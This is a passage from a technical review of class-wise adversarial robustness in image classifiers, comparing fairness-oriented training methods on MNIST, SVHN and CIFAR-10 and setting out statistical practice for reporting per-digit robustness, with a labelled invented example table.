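As Zhang and Evans expected, the gains also shrink as the list of confusions grows. Protecting a single digit cut its certified error by about three quarters, whereas protecting five digits cut theirs by only about 30%. If one network could match both the odd-digit and even-digit results, its certified error over all the digits would be 9.7%. The baseline, which was trained to protect all ten, had a certified error of 13.80%. This suggests that protecting the odd digits makes it harder to protect the even ones, and vice versa, although the baseline used a different training formula, which may account for some of the difference.

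### Fair Robust Learning

Zhang and Evans decide in advance which digits to protect. Fair Robust Learning, the method of Xu and colleagues (2021), looks for weak classes during training and adjusts to them. It splits a class's robust error into its clean error and its boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly when clean but wrongly under attack. The procedure has five steps:

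1. Start from an adversarially trained network, and set aside 300 training images of each class for validation.
2. Measure each class's clean error and boundary error on the validation images.
3. Compare each error with the average over all classes plus a tolerance τ of 5 or 7 percentage points.
4. Raise the training weight on any error above that limit, in proportion to the excess: $\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \alpha\,(R_i - \bar{R} - \tau)$. Weights on errors below the limit fall, but never below zero.
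5. Train with the new weights and return to step 2.

On the SVHN house numbers, average clean error after standard adversarial training was 9.4%. A tolerance of 5 points would set the limit at 14.4%, so the 8s (19.8%) and the 3s (15.8%) would gain weight.

Reweighting had a side effect. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error of deer in CIFAR-10, that error fell but the clean error of deer rose. They therefore added a second method that gives a weak class a larger perturbation budget during training:

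$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \epsilon_i \exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bndy},i} - \tau)\big)$$

With α = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5%, the budget for a class with a boundary error of 54% grows by 2.5% each round. Starting from 8/255, it reaches the method's cap of 16/255 after about 28 rounds. As printed, the formula doesn't subtract the average, so the budgets of stronger classes also grow, but more slowly. For deer, a larger training budget reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error.

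Of these fairness experiments, the ones on SVHN are the most relevant to the question about digits, although SVHN's digits are photographed rather than handwritten. All the networks were tested with the same PGD attack at 8/255, and the Fair Robust Learning rows use the 5-point tolerance. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its output probabilities change under attack. The TRADES row shows the version with the stronger penalty.

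| Training on SVHN | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the weakest digit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| TRADES | 56.9% | 23.4% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights only | 53.9% | 30.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning, budgets only | 51.1% | 33.0% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 56.1% | 36.0% |

The full method raised average robust accuracy by 2.5 points and the weakest digit's robust accuracy by 9.7. The 8s were weakest after PGD training, and no digit scored below 36.0% with the full method, so the 8s must have gained at least 9.7 points. Average clean error also fell, from 9.4% to 7.7%. On a wider network, the weakest digit gained 8.1 points and the average hardly changed.

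Fair Robust Learning further trained an already trained network, partly at larger perturbation budgets, so the extra training could explain some of the improvement. The published average for PGD training also doesn't match the per-digit errors, whose unweighted mean gives a robust accuracy of 45.4%. Unequal class sizes may account for part of the mismatch, but the change in the average is less certain than the change for the weakest digit.

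On CIFAR-10 photographs, the same method raised average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3% and that of the weakest class from 17.3% to 30.5%.

### Worst-class adversarial training

A year before Fair Robust Learning, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tried a simpler rule. After each pass through the training data, the rule raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, the most vulnerable class gained about 7 points of robust accuracy, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

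The rule takes no account of how far a class is from the average. The worst-class adversarial training of Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, uses the size of each class's loss and remembers its history. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it measures the loss on validation images and sets the weights for the next epoch:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\eta \sum_{\text{past epochs}} L_k\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(\eta \sum_{\text{past epochs}} L_j\big)}$$

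Here $L_k$ is the validation loss of class k, and η controls how strongly the weights respond to the losses. Suppose η is 0.1 and one class's loss is 0.5 higher than another's in every epoch. The first class's weight is then 1.6 times the other's after 10 epochs and 7.4 times after 40. The average loss over all classes also gets a weight, as if it were an eleventh class, so training can still improve overall robustness.

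Li and Liu present this as a way to help the weakest class with little loss in average accuracy. To show how sensitive the result is to the weights, they varied one weak CIFAR-10 class's share of the total weight. Raising the share from 0.05 to 0.15 improved the worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and reduced the average by 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 reduced both. But an equal share among ten classes would be 0.10, so the first half of the increase from 0.05 to 0.15 only brought the class up to equal weight.

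### Larger training budgets

Training one weak class with a larger perturbation radius can help it, but using a larger radius for every class seems to make robustness less even. According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), Ma and colleagues found in 2022 that adversarial training with a larger radius increased the variance between classes. They therefore added a penalty on that variance to the training objective, and described a trade-off between average robustness and fairness.

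If researchers raise the training and test budgets together, the variance between classes may grow only because they are comparing the classes at a different point on their degradation curves. Testing each network over a range of budgets would separate this effect from a change in the network. For MNIST, the range would need to include budgets well below 0.3, because at 0.3 some perturbations can alter the digit itself.

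### Methods from 2025

Anti-bias soft label distillation changes the labels instead of the class weights. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger teacher network assigns to each class. These probabilities, called soft labels, might be 70% cat and 20% dog for a cat image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives weak classes sharper labels, which put more probability on the right answer, and gives strong classes smoother ones.

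After each epoch, the method compares the student's loss on each class with the average and adjusts that class's temperature. As in Temperature-PGD, a lower temperature sharpens the teacher's labels by widening the ratios between the probabilities. The temperatures start at 1 and change by at most 0.1 per epoch at first, and the method normally keeps them between 0.5 and 5.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Zhao and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment without a teacher. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 80% of each label's probability on the right class, then used 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, and the average rose from 52.12% to 52.36%.

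Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, instead use the pattern of errors under attack. They arrange these errors in a matrix with one column for each true class and one row for each wrong answer. Each column adds up to that class's robust error, so the largest column sum is the worst-class robust error. The matrix's spectral norm is the most that it can stretch any vector. They prove that the worst-class error on new data is at most a constant times this norm on the training data, plus a term that depends on the network and the number of training images. During training, they add a penalty on the norm.

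This penalty is larger when a digit's errors are concentrated on one wrong digit than when they are spread over several. Suppose 30% of the 4s fail under attack and there are no other errors. If the network reads all the failed 4s as 9s, the spectral norm is 0.30. If the failures are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, it is only 0.10. The penalty should therefore act most strongly on concentrated confusions, such as those between 4s and 9s or 3s and 5s. Jin and colleagues report better worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but these datasets contain photographs rather than digits.

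They argue against reweighting because the weakest class on training images may not be the weakest on test images. They found that Fair Robust Learning made the ranking of classes from weakest to strongest less consistent between the two sets. That could happen even if the method worked well, because the ranking becomes more random as the classes become more equal. Fair Robust Learning and worst-class adversarial training also use validation images to set their weights, which should reduce the problem.

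*FERD*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), covers distillation without the original training data. It generates more artificial images for weakly robust classes and spreads the attacks used in training more evenly across the incorrect classes. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it improved worst-class robustness over earlier data-free methods by 15.1% under FGSM but only 2.7% under PGD.

### Comparing the methods on photographs

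How much a method seems to help depends heavily on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table also includes balance adversarial training and *DAFA* (2024). Balance adversarial training, from *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class and spreads the resulting misclassifications more evenly across the wrong classes. *DAFA* shifts boundaries between a weak class and its closest neighbours, because its analysis found this more effective than shifting boundaries with distant classes.

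| Training on CIFAR-10 photographs | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.44% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.9% |
| Balance adversarial training | 48.18% | 20.7% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 46.54% | 28.1% |
| Worst-class adversarial training | 45.97% | 29.5% |
| DAFA | 48.05% | 29.0% |
| Distillation without class temperatures (RSLAD) | 51.25% | 25.5% |
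| Anti-bias soft label distillation | 50.25% | 31.0% |

Fair Robust Learning scored 11.3 points higher than PGD training on the weakest class without lowering the average. It scored only 2.2 points higher than TRADES on the weakest class, and its average was 1.6 points lower. The choice of baseline helps explain why Xu and colleagues reported a higher average while Li and Liu criticised the same method for sacrificing average robustness.

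Compared with TRADES, the method it builds on, worst-class adversarial training gained 3.6 points on the weakest class and lost 2.2 points of average accuracy. Anti-bias soft label distillation has the best result for the weakest class, but its high average accuracy is due in large part to the teacher model. Compared with distillation without class temperatures, it gained 5.5 points on the weakest class and lost 1.0 point of average accuracy.

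The balance adversarial training paper reported gains of 5 to 10% in worst-class accuracy over other methods, but in Zhao and colleagues' comparison its weakest class did worse than under TRADES. They used the version of each network from the point in training where the mean of average and worst-class robustness was highest, because worst-class accuracy fluctuates during training. Differences of a point or two between methods may therefore not appear again in a second run.

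### Moving robustness between classes or finding more

One explanation for these gains is that training only moves a boundary away from a weak class and towards similar classes, which then lose robustness. Another is that training for average performance achieves less robustness than a better method could.

The change in average robustness shows how much the other classes lost when the weakest ones gained. DAFA's average was 0.12 points lower than that of TRADES, which is a total loss of 1.2 points over CIFAR-10's ten equally large classes. The class that was weakest under TRADES gained at least 3.1 points, so the other nine together lost at least 4.3. In the experiment with sharper labels, the two hardest classes gained 14.2 points combined, but the total over all ten rose by only 2.4. The other eight therefore lost 11.8 points, an average of about 1.5 each, which offset most of the gain.

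When Benz and colleagues gave the weakest CIFAR-10 class 100 times the normal weight in training on clean images, its clean accuracy rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%.

Fair Robust Learning on SVHN is the best evidence for unused robustness, since the weakest digit and the average both improved on PGD training. But this doesn't show that training for the average was the wrong goal. A network that is more robust on the 8s and no worse on other digits also has a better average, so the average objective should prefer it too. PGD training may have stopped short of the best network for its own goal, or learned protection that didn't carry over to test images. The average objective itself is at fault only when there is an exchange to make, for example if it gives up five points on the 8s to gain one point on each of six other digits. (The match isn't exact,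 because training minimises a loss rather than the number of errors.)

Xu and colleagues also studied a simplified problem with two classes, each normally distributed around its own average but one more spread out than the other. They proved that minimising average robust error, instead of average clean error, moves the boundary towards the more spread-out class. Weighting the classes differently could move it back, but this would raise the other class's robust error.

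The 2018 results show that handwritten 8s can be protected much better than the baseline suggested, but they don't distinguish between these explanations. A first check would be to certify the other nine digits on the network trained for 8s, especially the 3s and 5s, which Zheng and colleagues' network most often mistook attacked 8s for. This would show how many certified images the other digits lost when the 8s gained 161.

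Even a large loss wouldn't prove that the trade-off was necessary, because that network wasn't trained to keep the other digits robust. A better test would penalize all 90 possible confusions between digits, raise the penalties for the 8s step by step, and record every digit's certified error at each step. If the 8s improved at first while the 3s and 5s held steady, the baseline could have been more robust on 8s without becoming less robust on 3s and 5s. If the 3s and 5s got worse from the first step, the 8s were improving at their expense.

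## How to report robustness class by class

If ten classes are equally large, the average robust accuracy can be 95% while one class is at 50%, if the other nine are at 100%. MNIST digits differ in class size, so the smallest class can fall even lower. An overall robust accuracy of 95% means 500 failures among the 10,000 test images. If all 500 were 5s, the smallest class, only 392 of its 892 images (44%) would still be classified correctly.

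### A procedure

The following order works for any digit classifier.

1. Choose the norm and several budgets before looking at any results. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, steps of 0.05 from 0 to 0.3 would cover most of the budgets in the studies above, although near 0.3 some changes alter the digit itself.
2. Run the same strong attack on every image, with the same number of steps and restarts for each digit. With several attacks, count an image as robust only if all of them fail. An image that fails at one budget also counts as a failure at every larger one.
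3. Divide by all the test images of the digit, including those that the network misreads when clean.
4. Plot the ten degradation curves on one graph, with clean accuracy at ε = 0.
5. Add a table of source digits by target digits. An untargeted attack shows which wrong digit the network gives. Nine targeted attacks per image cost more, but they show every wrong digit that the attacker can reach.
6. Retrain the network from several random seeds and repeat the measurements.
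7. State how many images of each digit were tested, how they were chosen, how many stayed correct, and an interval for each result.

Papers can give conflicting accounts of how images were chosen. Kielhöfer and colleagues write that they took the first 100 images of each digit, as in the per-class study by Bosman and colleagues, but Bosman and colleagues write that they drew theirs at random. The difference matters because the images at the front of the MNIST test file are easier.

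Accuracy needs to be averaged across seeds for each digit before the worst digit is identified. Suppose one training run gives 85% for the 3s and 95% for the 8s, and a second run gives the reverse. The average of the two worst results is 85%, but both digits average 90% and neither is consistently weak. Five runs on the same 974 eights are also not equivalent to one run on 4,870 eights, because an image close to a decision boundary in one run is likely to be close to one in the others.

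### How far chance can move one digit's result

If each image counts as an independent success or failure, a rate p measured on n images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. Zhang and Evans's baseline network had a certified robust error of 22.28% on 974 eights, which gives an interval of ±2.6 points. The same rate measured on 100 images would have an interval of ±8 points, from about 14% to 30%.

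This formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. For three of the 1,135 ones, the same verification method failed to rule out a 9. The formula gives an interval from −0.03% to 0.56%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96, it runs from 0.09% to 0.77%.

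Both intervals cover only the chance variation in which images ended up in the test set. They don't cover errors an attack missed, safe images a verifier couldn't certify, or differences between training runs. They may also be too narrow if one person wrote several of the images, since those images are likely to fail together.

### Gaps that chance creates

If all ten digits have a true robust accuracy of 90% and each is tested on 100 images, the standard error for each digit is 3 points. Sampling error alone then produces an expected gap of 3.08 standard errors (about 9 points) between the highest and lowest scores, and the gap exceeds 4.47 standard errors (about 13 points) in 5% of experiments.

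| Images per digit | Average gap by chance | Gap exceeded in 5% of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 points | 13.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |

Tian and colleagues measured a 6-point gap on MNIST after adversarial training, which is too large to be chance alone. If ten digits each had a true robust accuracy of 95% and 1,000 images, the gap would average 2.1 points and exceed 3.1 points in only 5% of experiments. Chance alone could explain their 0.98-point gap for the network trained on clean images, because the gap would average 0.97 points if every digit had a true clean accuracy of 99%. Chance matters little for the 35-point gap on SVHN. Even at an accuracy of 50%, where chance has the largest effect, it would create an average gap of only 5 points with 1,000 images per digit.

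Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the range and other common measures of inequality between groups are too high on average, because they treat sampling noise as real differences. For the variance between groups, the bias has a simple form, and they subtract it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

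Here $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy of group k, $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is its standard error and K is the number of groups. A negative result counts as zero.

In an invented example, the ten digits have robust accuracies of 98, 97, 96, 96, 95, 95, 94, 94, 93 and 82%. Their variance is 20, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. With 100 images per digit, the average squared standard error is 5.5. Subtracting it from the variance leaves 14.5, a standard deviation of 3.8 points. With 1,000 images per digit, the correction changes the standard deviation by less than 0.1 points.

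A bootstrap, which resamples the test images and recalculates the result each time, doesn't remove the bias and adds a second round of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with about 50 people each and no true differences. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even with the correction above. When they subtracted roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap estimate, over 99% of the intervals contained zero. Ten digits with 1,000 images each are a much easier case, but a study with 100 images per digit should make this second correction.

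### Choosing the worst digit after seeing the results

The lowest of ten class accuracies is usually below that digit's true accuracy, because a digit is more likely to come last if its sample was unlucky. In the example where all ten digits have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 images each, the lowest result averages 85.4%. In 22% of experiments, the ordinary 95% interval for the lowest-scoring digit lies entirely below 90%.

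One solution is to widen all ten intervals so that they are all correct at once in at least 95% of experiments. The Bonferroni correction allows each interval a 0.5% chance of missing the true value, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.81 and makes the intervals about 43% wider. They then hold for whichever digit turns out worst. Zhang and Evans chose 0s and 8s as examples of low and high vulnerability, so the correction applies to their results. The adjusted Wilson intervals for certified error are 2.3% to 5.8% for the 0s and 18.8% to 26.2% for the 8s, so the difference remains after the correction. An evaluator who searches for the worst result over ten digits and seven budgets makes 70 comparisons and needs a z of about 3.4.

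Another solution is to split the test images in half, choose the digit with the lowest accuracy on one half, and measure its accuracy on the other. The second measurement is unbiased for the chosen digit, but its confidence interval is about 41% wider than with all the images. The chosen digit may also not be truly the weakest, so this method tends to overstate the accuracy of the worst class.

### Four ways to summarise ten results

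In April 2026, Shah and colleagues proposed four measures of how evenly robustness is distributed. They apply them to their certified score for each class, but the formulas also work with robust accuracies. If $s_k$ is the result for class k and $\bar{s}$ is the unweighted mean, the measures are:

- the range, $\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k$, which is the class gap
- the normalised Gini coefficient, $\sum_i \sum_j |s_i - s_j| \,/\, (2K^2\bar{s})$, which is 0 when all classes are equal
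- the worst class, $\min_k s_k$
- the penalised mean, $\bar{s} - \lambda \cdot \text{range}$, where λ sets the size of the penalty and Shah and colleagues use 0.5.

The ten class accuracies have a mean of 94% and run from 82% for the worst class to 98% for the best, a range of 16 points. The absolute differences over all ordered pairs of digits add up to 376, so the Gini coefficient is 376/(2 × 100 × 94) = 0.02. The penalised mean is 94 − 8 = 86%.

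The robust errors for the ten digits here are 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 18%. The Gini coefficient of the corresponding accuracies is 0.02, which suggests almost perfect equality, although one digit fails more than twice as often as any other. Ten accuracies spaced evenly from 88.9% to 99.1% have the same mean and the same coefficient but no outlier. The coefficient also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracies or errors. For the errors it is 0.31, because the differences between digits are the same but the mean is 6% instead of 94%.

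The penalised mean can also hide a weak class. Ten digits that each have a robust accuracy of 86% would get the same score as these ten. Whether the two sets are equally good depends on how much the weakest digit matters, which the choice of λ decides implicitly. The worst class's accuracy and the range are easier to interpret, provided that the interval for the worst class accounts for choosing that class because its accuracy was lowest.

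### What the measures found on 22 networks

Shah and colleagues applied the measures to 17 networks for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cats were the weakest CIFAR-10 class in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Automobiles were the strongest class in ten. Shah and colleagues take this consistency across training methods as a sign that the weakness comes from the data. The results were less consistent across the verified MNIST networks.

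They also report that more robust networks treat classes less equally, but this depends on the measure. Across the 17 CIFAR-10 networks in their table, the overall score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the range but −0.81 with the Gini coefficient, so higher-scoring networks are more equal when measured by the Gini coefficient. The network labelled Wu2020 has the smallest range (0.11), but its average score is so low that its Gini coefficient (0.19) is higher than the top-scoring network's (0.11).

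Ranking by the penalised mean changes the order of the networks. Augustin2020, which has the largest range, drops from second place to fifth.

Some of the ranges are also small compared with their uncertainty. With 1,000 images per class, the paper guarantees with 95% confidence that every class score is accurate to within 0.069, and the range to within about 0.14. Three of the 17 ranges are smaller than 0.14, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out equal class scores in those networks.

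On ImageNet, two networks had a worst-class score of 0.000. An image scores zero only if the network misclassifies it or has no lead, so before any attack these networks must have misclassified almost every image in their worst class or classified it with almost no lead. The 50,000 test images include only 50 per class, and for samples of that size the paper's formula guarantees a class score only to within 0.41.

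### What the certificate assumes

The four measures are only as good as the scores behind them. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, give each image a score based on the network's probabilities:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{t\neq y} p_t(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

Computing the score takes one pass through the network and no attack, so it is up to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack. Li and colleagues state that the score's average over images from a generative model is a certified lower bound on the average ℓ2 critical perturbation of those images. Shah and colleagues average it within each class and treat it as a lower bound for every image.

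This can't hold for every network, because the score depends on the temperature. Dividing all of a network's scores by a temperature T never changes which class comes first, so every boundary and every critical perturbation stays where it was. The probabilities do change, and g changes with them. Suppose a network with two classes leads by 1 on a typical image of a weak class and by 4 on a typical image of a strong class:

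| Temperature | Score, weak class | Score, strong class | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 27 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If the strong-class image lies only 0.1 from the boundary, its score is a valid lower bound at T = 27 but not at the other three temperatures. The score is a valid lower bound when the lead in probability changes by no more than 0.80 per unit of ℓ2 distance. An ordinary network may exceed this limit, so the certificate needs a separate proof that the network is smooth enough.

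Li and colleagues compared the score with the smallest successful change that an attack could find. The score never exceeded that change for 20 generated images, and the averages for 17 CIFAR-10 networks followed the same pattern. But the attack may have missed smaller changes, so a score could pass this test and still be too high to be a valid bound. They also left out networks with no robust accuracy, which are the most likely to change too steeply.

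The score may still be useful for ranking groups within a network. Li and colleagues used it on DeepFace, a face-recognition system, and found that its gender classification was less robust for young faces than for old ones, and less robust for faces with glasses than for faces without. A separate attack showed the same differences.

Both papers tune the temperature. Li and colleagues choose the temperature at which the ranking of networks best matches the results of an attack. This raised the score of one network, Ding2020MMA, from 0.112 to 0.909, although the network itself was unchanged. Shah and colleagues match the ranking to clean accuracy instead, which requires no attack. On CIFAR-10, this raised the rank correlation with an attack-based leaderboard from 0.66 to 0.87. This method assumes that more robust networks are also more accurate on clean images, although Shah and colleagues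 describe a tension between the two in their introduction. The ranges and Gini coefficients they published come from untuned scores, so tuning would change them too.

The score is also hard to use on MNIST because it measures ℓ2 changes, while most of the digit studies limit ℓ∞ changes. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by up to ε can produce an ℓ2 change as large as 28ε, so even the highest possible score, 1.25, would guarantee safety only up to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.045. Most of those studies use 0.2 or 0.3. The score also depends on the generator drawing every digit well.

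### Digits that attract errors

Per-class robust accuracy measures weakness in source classes. It doesn't show which digit an attacker can most easily make the network output. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measure this with a class-wise false positive score:

$$\text{CFPS}(c) = \frac{\text{images of other classes that the network reads as } c}{\text{all misread images}}$$

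If errors were spread evenly across the ten classes, each class would account for about 10% of them. In Zheng and colleagues' undefended MNIST network, 5s accounted for far more than that and 0s for far less.

On CIFAR-10, the score separates classes that are often misclassified from classes that other images are often mistaken for. Under PGD, Medi and colleagues found that deer were classified correctly least often, while cat was the most common wrong prediction. With a much smaller budget (2/255), targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 also succeeded more often when the target was a cat than when it was a deer. They suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that the network's region for cats borders those of most other classes.

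The score is a share of errors, so a report should also give the total number of errors. A digit that receives 5 of 10 errors scores 50%, but one that receives 100 of 1,000 scores only 10%. The share of other digits' images that the network classifies as c avoids this problem, and Zhang and Evans's 5.24% for the 8s is a certified version of that measure.

Medi and colleagues compare their score with a "class-wise accuracy" that differs from the per-class accuracy used here. As printed, their formula for a class c counts an image of any other class as correct whenever the network doesn't classify it as c. If a network misclassified every 8 in the MNIST test set but never classified another digit as an 8, its class-wise accuracy for the 8s would be 90.3%, even though its per-class accuracy would be zero.

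### Reporting a budget instead of an accuracy

Kielhöfer and colleagues (2025) choose an acceptable failure rate σ, such as 5%, and report the largest budget at which no more than that share of images fails. The usual approach is to choose a budget and report how many images withstand it. They call their measure the robustness margin, and it describes a whole set of images rather than a single one.

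A confidence interval for the σ-quantile of the critical perturbations can be computed without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second-lowest critical perturbation to the eleventh-lowest. Assuming that the critical perturbations are log-normal gives narrower intervals. On three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 images with the log-normal method, and at least 200 without it, to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust.

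For ten digits, this would mean 1,000 to 2,000 images per network. Complete verification reportedly takes nearly two hours per image on average, so 1,000 images would take about 78 days if searched one after another. The method that needs less compute also assumes that each digit's critical perturbations are log-normal, which nobody seems to have tested for single digits.

The measure leaves out images that the network already misclassifies, which can greatly change the result. At σ = 5%, Kielhöfer and colleagues found mnist-net and mnist_relu_4_1024 equally robust. But the second network misclassified 65 of its 1,000 test images before any attack. If those errors count as failures, they already exceed the 5% limit, so the network's robustness margin is zero. A report on individual digits should therefore either count clean errors as failures or print the clean accuracy next to the margin.

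### A model reporting table

This table shows invented accuracies for an MNIST network on each of the ten digits. The attack is 100-step PGD with ten random restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, run on all 10,000 test images. The Wilson intervals are adjusted for ten digits.

| Digit | Test images | Correct when clean | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy (interval) | Most common wrong digit | Other digits read as this one |
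|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 974 | 951 | 97.0% (95.1–98.2) | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,129 | 1,112 | 98.0% (96.4–98.9) | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,032 | 1,018 | 980 | 95.0% (92.7–96.6) | 7 | 52 |
| 3 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 949 | 94.0% (91.5–95.7) | 5 | 118 |
| 4 | 982 | 970 | 933 | 95.0% (92.7–96.6) | 9 | 66 |
| 5 | 892 | 881 | 830 | 93.0% (90.3–95.1) | 3 | 104 |
| 6 | 958 | 947 | 920 | 96.0% (93.9–97.5) | 5 | 40 |
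| 7 | 1,028 | 1,013 | 987 | 96.0% (93.9–97.4) | 9 | 47 |
| 8 | 974 | 959 | 799 | 82.0% (78.3–85.2) | 3 | 61 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 993 | 948 | 94.0% (91.5–95.7) | 4 | 73 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,884 | 9,409 | 94.1% | | 591 |

A full report would repeat the table for each budget and training seed and add a column for certified accuracy where a verifier can compute it.

The intervals help readers avoid both overlooking real differences between digits and inferring ones that may be due to chance. The 8s are clearly the weakest digit, because the top of their interval (85.2%) is below the bottom of every other digit's. The 5s have the second-lowest accuracy, but their interval overlaps those of the 3s and 9s almost completely, so the data don't support calling them the second-weakest digit.

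The 3s are fairly robust, with a robust accuracy of 94%, but 118 of the 591 errors are other digits misread as 3s, a false positive score of 20%. Robust accuracy for the 3s doesn't count these errors. If misreading another digit as a 3 is the serious error, for example on a cheque, the 3s deserve as much attention as the 8s.

The two columns of correct images show where each digit's errors come from. The network misreads 15 of the 8s when clean and another 160 under attack, so the attack causes almost all of the errors on 8s. Readers can also use the counts to check which denominator was used. Dividing the 799 eights still correct under attack by the 959 that were correct when clean would give 83.3%, instead of the 82.0% obtained by dividing by all 974. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of clean errors.
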